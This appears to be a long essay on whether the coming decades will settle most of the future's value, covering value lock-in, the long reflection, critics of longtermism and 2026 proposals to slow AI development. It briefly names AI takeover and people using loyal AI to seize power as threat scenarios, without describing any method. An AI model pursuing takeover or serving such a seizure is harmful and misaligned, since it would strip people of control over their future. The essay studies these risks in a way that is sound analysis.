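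Destroying a set of values seems to be much easier than preserving one, and the effects can last without anyone maintaining them. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them. By 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe, and it never recovered, even though the papacy failed to preserve the medieval order.

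Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, questions whether the present is unusually open. MacAskill compares today's society to molten glass, and to the age of the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, when many philosophies competed. Schliesser replies that MacAskill offers no measure of how malleable a society is, and sometimes describes modern culture as rather uniform. The Hundred Schools also flourished during the Warring States period, which suggests that the absence of an empire helped keep values diverse.

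Schliesser also argues that lock-in would require something close to world peace, since Finnveden and colleagues assume that most of the world's powers agree to set up a lasting institution. But lock-in could happen without that agreement if a single country fixed its own values and later conquered the others, or simply kept its share of the world. Schliesser is more convincing in doubting that technology by itself makes values more alike. Writing, for example, preserved old ideas but also allowed many more new ones to spread. Values would be much harder to lock in across many well-armed states with different values than under one world government.

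### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The estimate may seem odd, since extinction looks like the largest possible change.

An example based on MacAskill's other estimates makes this less puzzling. In *Better Futures*, he estimates that we have a more than 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that if we do avoid it, the expected value of the future is less than 10 percent of the best that could feasibly happen. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 percent, and that a surviving civilization has a 10 percent chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise ends up with one worth nothing. Learning whether humanity survived would then remove only about 2 percent of the variance in the future's value, because survival would usually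 lead to a future worth nothing anyway.

Removing a third of the variance this century would take much more. For example, there might be a 79 percent chance that by 2100 the best future is out of reach, and a 21 percent chance that it is still possible, in which case it would have a 39 percent chance of happening. This is a bold claim about the next 74 years. The example is also extreme because it allows only two outcomes. If every surviving civilization did about equally well, extinction would account for nearly all the variance, and it would hardly matter who came first.

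The inputs to the one-third figure are not very stable. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill thought in 2022 that the expected value of the future, given survival, was less than 1 percent of what it might be. He later raised this to nearly 10 percent, then settled on 5 to 10 percent. Since a few new arguments can change this estimate severalfold, it is a weak basis for the one-third figure, which is best read as a rough indication that the share is large.

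### Whether effects wash out

Critics of longtermism often say that the effects of present actions *wash out*, meaning that after some date they make little or no predictable difference. Suppose a reform makes the world 1 percent better, and the improvement halves every century. Its total benefit would equal about 1.4 years of civilization. If the same reform had a 5 percent chance of lasting undiminished for a million years, the expected benefit would equal 500 years of civilization. Critics therefore have to show that persistence is extremely unlikely, not just that most effects fade.

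Thorstad argues in *The scope of longtermism* that for most actions, the probability of a long-run effect falls faster than the size of the effect grows. For example, if the effects follow a normal distribution centered on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives, the chance of a benefit worth more than fifty lives is less than one in a million. Enormous benefits then add almost nothing to the expected value because they are so improbable. He also cites research on historical persistence, which he thinks gives little reason to expect most actions to have large lasting effects.

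Thorstad allows for exceptions, such as a survey funded by the US Congress that mapped about 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide for $70 million. He accepts that its long-term benefits may have outweighed anything else the money could have done. MacAskill lists species extinction and the preservation of information among past effects that have persisted.

This objection is convincing for most of what people do. The 5 percent in the example was the chance that the reform would last, and very few reforms have a chance anywhere near that high. But we can't infer from research on ordinary historical events how long the effects of founding a world government with ageless enforcers would last. The wash-out objection greatly reduces the number of decisions that could matter for most of the future, but it doesn't show that there are none.

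### Whether reflection leads everyone to the same place

A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictator would probably work out what makes the future good and bring it about. If they are right, who arrives first matters little. People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, liberal values have spread widely, and superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes in anyone's reasoning.

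Forethought replies that people agree mostly about things that are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfying desires both want to cure malaria. With mature technology, the first might create minds in permanent bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider close to worthless. Their goals diverge more the further each is pursued, just as two people who set off from the same spot in directions 5 degrees apart are less than a meter apart after 10 meters and nearly 9 miles apart after 100 miles.

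That comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together, as climbing the same mountain would. Forethought answers that people's values may not converge whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people won't want to learn them or act on them. If there are none, people who begin with different values have no obvious reason to end up with the same ones. The spread of liberal values may have been a historical accident, or a result of industrial economies and trade that won't continue once AI does the work.

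Greater wealth may not make people more altruistic either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of those earnings. Some people might also prevent reflection from changing their minds. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who uses future technology to become permanently certain of their faith. Convergence would then require powerful people to reflect before they could edit their own beliefs, so the order of events could matter here too.

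The case against full convergence is strong, but Forethought's standard is demanding. It requires people to agree closely enough to achieve at least half the value of the best feasible future. People might fall short of that and still all come to reject torture and slavery. Anyone who thinks most decent societies are about equally good could consider that enough convergence, and would care much less about who comes first.

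Trade could also reduce the importance of who comes first. If most people wanted a pleasant version of ordinary life and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. The exact balance of power between them would matter little as long as neither had complete control, since a group with complete control would have no need to trade.

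### Whether anyone can tell which way to push

The outcome could depend on present choices even if no one knows which choices are better. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that we can't be justified in believing that any action now available will have a non-negligible positive influence on the world more than a billion years from now. He shows how easy it is to make a case for terrible actions. Suppose a nuclear war had a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity, but if it didn't, it would frighten the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 percent per century. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years would rise from 13.3 to 14 percent.

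Without recommending a war, he argues that people can't test such stories and tend to believe the ones they find appealing. A commenter on Schliesser's post makes the same point with the example of a ruler in the year 1000 who tries to increase human happiness in our time. The commenter says we would find this ruler's arrogance laughable.

This is the strongest of the objections, and it works well against detailed plans. Nobody can say with much confidence whether a particular law on AI will improve the world in a million years. The objection is less convincing when an action affects the outcome directly and in few steps. MacAskill argues that people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. If a dictatorship could last for a million years, it doesn't take a long chain of speculation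 to expect that preventing it would be an improvement.

A ruler in the year 1000 could not have planned for our happiness, but could have foreseen that burning the only copy of a book would deprive later generations of it. The long-term effects of most choices about AI are harder to foresee. For example, whether American or Chinese dominance would be better for the world in the long run depends on how each country would change once it was dominant, and people can judge that far less reliably than they can judge the two governments today.

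## What choices would remain, and what can wait

If nobody today can tell which long-run future would be best, people could leave the decision to descendants who know more. The argument about technological maturity seems to rule this out, because the important things would be settled by the time those descendants arrived. But the claim that later generations will gain few new capabilities is different from the claim that they will have few choices, and the two are easily confused.

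### More capabilities, more choices

A mature civilization gains few new capabilities by definition, but it would probably have more options than any society before it. A new capability normally adds an option without removing any, because people can leave it unused. In 1900, for example, no doctor could choose whether to give a patient penicillin. If a society can use or ignore each of 10 capabilities independently, it has 2^10, or 1,024, combinations to choose from, and with 20 capabilities it has more than a million.

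Those options disappear only if somebody closes them. A government with loyal AI soldiers could forbid every way of life but its own, and settlers could claim a star system that they can defend forever. People could also accidentally let a species die out without storing its DNA. In each case, another civilization with the same capabilities could have kept the option open.

Karnofsky calls the most controlled of his three long-run futures "full discretionary lock-in". It is discretionary in that the government in control would have more choice than any government in history, though everybody else would have lost theirs. If that government never used its choice, as with the small group in MacAskill's example, the future would still be settled.

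So the argument that rapid technological maturity makes the coming decades decisive needs another premise. It must also be true that either someone permanently settles the large choices during the approach to maturity or soon afterward, or the people who control those choices will predictably never reconsider them. This is quite likely if power becomes concentrated. If power stays divided and people want to keep deliberating, civilization could reach maturity in 2045 with its biggest decisions still to be made.

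### The long reflection

Ord recommends a future like this in *The Precipice*. Humanity would first reach what he calls existential security, where the risk of a permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future is best. Most people could get on with their lives during this period, which Ord calls the *long reflection*. Humanity would wait until it was over to do anything vast and irreversible, like filling other galaxies with a particular kind of mind.

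Humanity would lose very little by waiting. The most distant galaxies still reachable are about 16 billion light-years away, and the expansion of the universe moves that boundary inward by about one light-year a year, measured by where galaxies are now, so the reachable region loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year. Reflecting for 10,000 years would forgo about two millionths of it.

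The reflection might not take many calendar years either. Karnofsky points out that digital people, minds that run as software, could experience a great deal of time before this century ends. If they thought a thousand times as fast as humans, they could fit 10,000 years of discussion into ten calendar years. The largest decisions could then come after technological maturity and still fall within the coming decades.

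For any of this to happen, humanity would have to survive, no person or AI could have a monopoly on force that it meant to keep, and nobody could have already claimed the galaxy. The people doing the reflecting would also have to be able to change their minds, which rules out a population whose rulers designed it to agree with them. Finally, the peace would have to last. A 90 percent chance of completing 500 years of reflection would require a yearly risk of upheaval below about 1 in 4,700. For 10,000 years, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 95,000.

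MacAskill points out in *What We Owe the Future* that to stop anyone from locking in their values, people would have to lock in some institutions that protect the discussion. The long reflection is therefore open to Hanson's worry about any authority that restrains competition.

The coming decades remain important despite the prospect of the long reflection, because they would determine whether it takes place. The more likely it is to happen, the less decisive they are. Suppose reflection gives humanity a 60 percent chance of the best future, while people who fix their values early have a 10 percent chance of choosing it, and every other future is worth nothing. If reflection has a 50 percent chance of happening, the coming decades account for 47 percent of the variance in the future's value, and the reflection accounts for the rest. If it has a 90 percent chance of happening, the coming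 decades account for only 13 percent.

### What can wait for better AI

A skeptic might say that all preparation except AI safety is pointless. If superintelligent AI turns against people, their other plans won't matter, and if it helps them, it can solve the remaining problems better than they can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this reasoning for some problems. Once AI can search for drugs, for example, it will far outdo the people who search by hand today. Nanotechnology and techniques for shaping human preferences will probably arrive late, so MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing for them now, although they would like a few people to develop expertise in these areas.

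Other problems arise before the AI that could solve them. During an intelligence explosion, a group of people could use moderately capable AI to seize a country. Superintelligent AI might later be able to work out how to restore a balance of power, but it would belong to the group that had seized the country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise earlier than the danger of an AI takeover, because AI that helps willing humans starts with the power those humans already have.

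Some opportunities won't last. For example, machine-learning researchers could agree to refuse work from any company that crosses certain red lines. Companies would have to take that threat seriously now, but not once AI can do the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027.

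Early rules can also set precedents. The last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect important new agreements by about 2027, and these could still be in force when companies start mining asteroids. But the old treaty has lasted through nearly 60 years of progress at an ordinary pace. In the conservative scenario, a new treaty would go through the same amount of change in a little over four years at first, and in about a year and a half by the end of the decade. With so much changing, the precedents it sets may not last nearly as long.

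Cleverness also does little to shorten some delays. Politicians usually serve for years, and replacing a company's chief executive can take months or longer, so whoever is in charge when the explosion begins may be in charge for most of it. If voters want responsible leaders during the explosion, they have to choose them before it begins.

The last reason is that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, which philosophers call a *veil of ignorance*. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20 percent chance of winning the race to superintelligence and taking everything. It would do better to accept a guaranteed 20 percent of the resources, provided each additional unit is worth less to it than the one before. If satisfaction grows with the square root of resources, for example, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. The likely winner can also gain from such a deal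 before the race is decided, but afterward it would only be giving up a fifth of what it had. The bargain works less well with anyone who values the last galaxy as much as the first, because for them the guarantee is worth no more than the gamble.

People could also deliberately postpone a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least for a time or unless there is wide approval. That would keep one of the largest choices open until people had superintelligent advice about it. But they might not use that advice, since officials who can consult impartial experts today often pick advisers for their loyalty instead.

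### A missile crisis in thirty-one hours

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 running ten times as fast. Their thought experiment gives a separate reason not to leave everything until the explosion begins, which is that people would have less time to make critical decisions. In this compressed century, the world comes close to nuclear war more than once a year on average. The Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Aboard a Soviet submarine, Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

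If everything sped up equally, including thought, the crisis would still feel like 13 days to the people in it, and they would make the same decisions. The danger comes from technology speeding up while human brains don't.

The extra time mattered in the real crisis. President Kennedy learned of the missiles on October 16, 1962, and most of his advisers at first favored bombing them. By October 20 he had settled on a naval blockade. None of them knew that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. At ten times the speed, those four days would have been less than ten hours. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks." They would have had less than 24 hours if events had moved more than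 about four times as fast.

Compressing history doesn't reduce the number of crises. Suppose a century contains 30 crises, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster when leaders have time to think. The chance of getting through all 30 without disaster is 74 percent. If haste raises the risk to 3 percent each time, that chance falls to 40 percent.

AI advisers could help a great deal by preparing in seconds the kind of options that took Kennedy's staff days during the Cuban missile crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree, but expect slow human judgment and institutional schedules to remain a bottleneck. A president could remove that bottleneck by letting AI make the decision. Whoever trained the AI would then have made much of the decision in advance, perhaps without having considered that particular crisis.

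### If nothing lasts

Even if no ruler or creed can last, and billions of unpredictable years follow the automation of research, Karnofsky argues that this century could still be the most important one *for humanity*, because it would be people's last chance to shape the handover from humans.

This fallback doesn't depend on technology having a limit, so doubts about how far away maturity is don't affect it. It does depend on AI transforming the world, an assumption Karnofsky considers a more serious weak point in his series than the thin discussion of lock-in. He also says he cares more about whether the series points to badly neglected issues than about whether its title is true.

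The fallback is plausible, but being the last chance to do something doesn't by itself make a period important. The final years of the sailing ship, for example, weren't important just because they were the last chance to improve sailing ships. The handover matters for other reasons. It would affect billions of people, who could end up rich and free or could die. How the first digital people are treated would also matter to them, whatever happened a million years later. These are good reasons to care about this century, even for someone with no interest in the far future. But they don't show that this century settles most of what will ever happen, which is the conclusion of the larger argument.

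### Choosing the pace

How fast we approach technological maturity is partly a choice, and in late 2026 two leading AI companies said publicly that the pace should be slower. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing its risks can keep up. On November 30 he announced a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore 2026) reports that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make it up.

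A six-week delay would set progress back by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

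Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model, during which the company should not use it to improve later models. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment.

| Measure | Modeled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until nearly all office work is |
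| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated, and 3.5 to 5 months until nearly all office work is |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The waits add up over several generations of AI, but research continues during each one because companies keep using their best earlier model, which is only slightly worse.

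The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. After the September essay, he complained that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 rather than stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström 2026), he corrected the figure to 85 and repeated that the driver should stop. The comparison is fair if the edge could be anywhere, but less so if a slower driver can see further. Amodei's case for slowing depends on safety research being able to catch up.

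Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Competition limits how much one company or country can slow down alone. In the announcement quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If both are right, the United States could not slow down alone for that long without losing its lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

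OpenAI's proposal concerns how capable AI becomes as well as how fast. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that the limits could rise as safety measures improved and human abilities grew. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Downes is probably right if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if outsiders judge them, since a company might then wait years for permission.

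A limit also needs a measure, and in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests *perplexity*, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki wants companies to agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can better understand and monitor AI.

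Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes their perplexities hard to compare. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one in four. If the word is one token for the first model, its perplexity is 4. If the second divides the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, though it predicts the word no better. Companies could correct for this by counting words or letters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing down, partly because companies could game them. For instance, a company could evade a limit by building an extremely capable model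 that never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly.

A limit on how smart AI becomes also leaves companies free to run more copies, which alone could multiply research effort enormously and keep technology moving quickly toward maturity. OpenAI's limits might therefore help people understand the AI they use without giving them much more time to adapt to what it invents.

### Less decisive, or only longer

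If every step toward maturity took five times as long and nothing else changed, a decisive decade would become a decisive half-century. The period as a whole would matter as much as before, though each year in it would matter less.

In practice, a slower approach would change other things too, because people don't slow down along with technology. They would have more time for each decision, and more elections in which to replace bad leaders. A head start would also matter less. A three-month lead gives a 19 percent advantage if capability doubles every year, but only 3.5 percent if it doubles every five years. That would make it harder for anyone to get far enough ahead to take away everyone else's choices. If keeping power divided in this way raised the chance of a long reflection from 50 to 90 percent, the period would become less decisive, with the share of the variance settled in it falling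 from 47 to 13 percent in the example above.

The slowdowns available in 2026 are far too small for that. Adding 126 days to a decade that contains a century of progress would reduce the acceleration from tenfold to about 9.7-fold. Compressed at these rates, the missile crisis would last 32 hours instead of 31. A few extra months could still be very valuable to a safety team close to solving a particular problem.

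Delaying the start of the intelligence explosion would not necessarily slow it down. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might help to start it earlier. If companies found the easy improvements in software now, fewer would be left when AI took over the research, and progress would peak at a lower speed. This suggestion conflicts with calls for a pause, during which computing power might accumulate and make the later acceleration steeper. Starting earlier is also risky, because it leaves people less time to prepare.

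Another suggestion is that a country could build a large lead and then use it to slow down safely. But a lead of two or three years might let that country take control of everyone else. Proponents would have the leader promise to share power and benefits afterward, but they admit that such a promise would be very hard to make believable.

An effective global slowdown would need someone to enforce it. Giving a single world authority permanent power to do so would raise the same problem as a permanent ban on technology, since creating that authority could itself be a lock-in event. A treaty that several governments had to renew every few years would be much safer in this respect, though any one of them could end it by refusing to renew.
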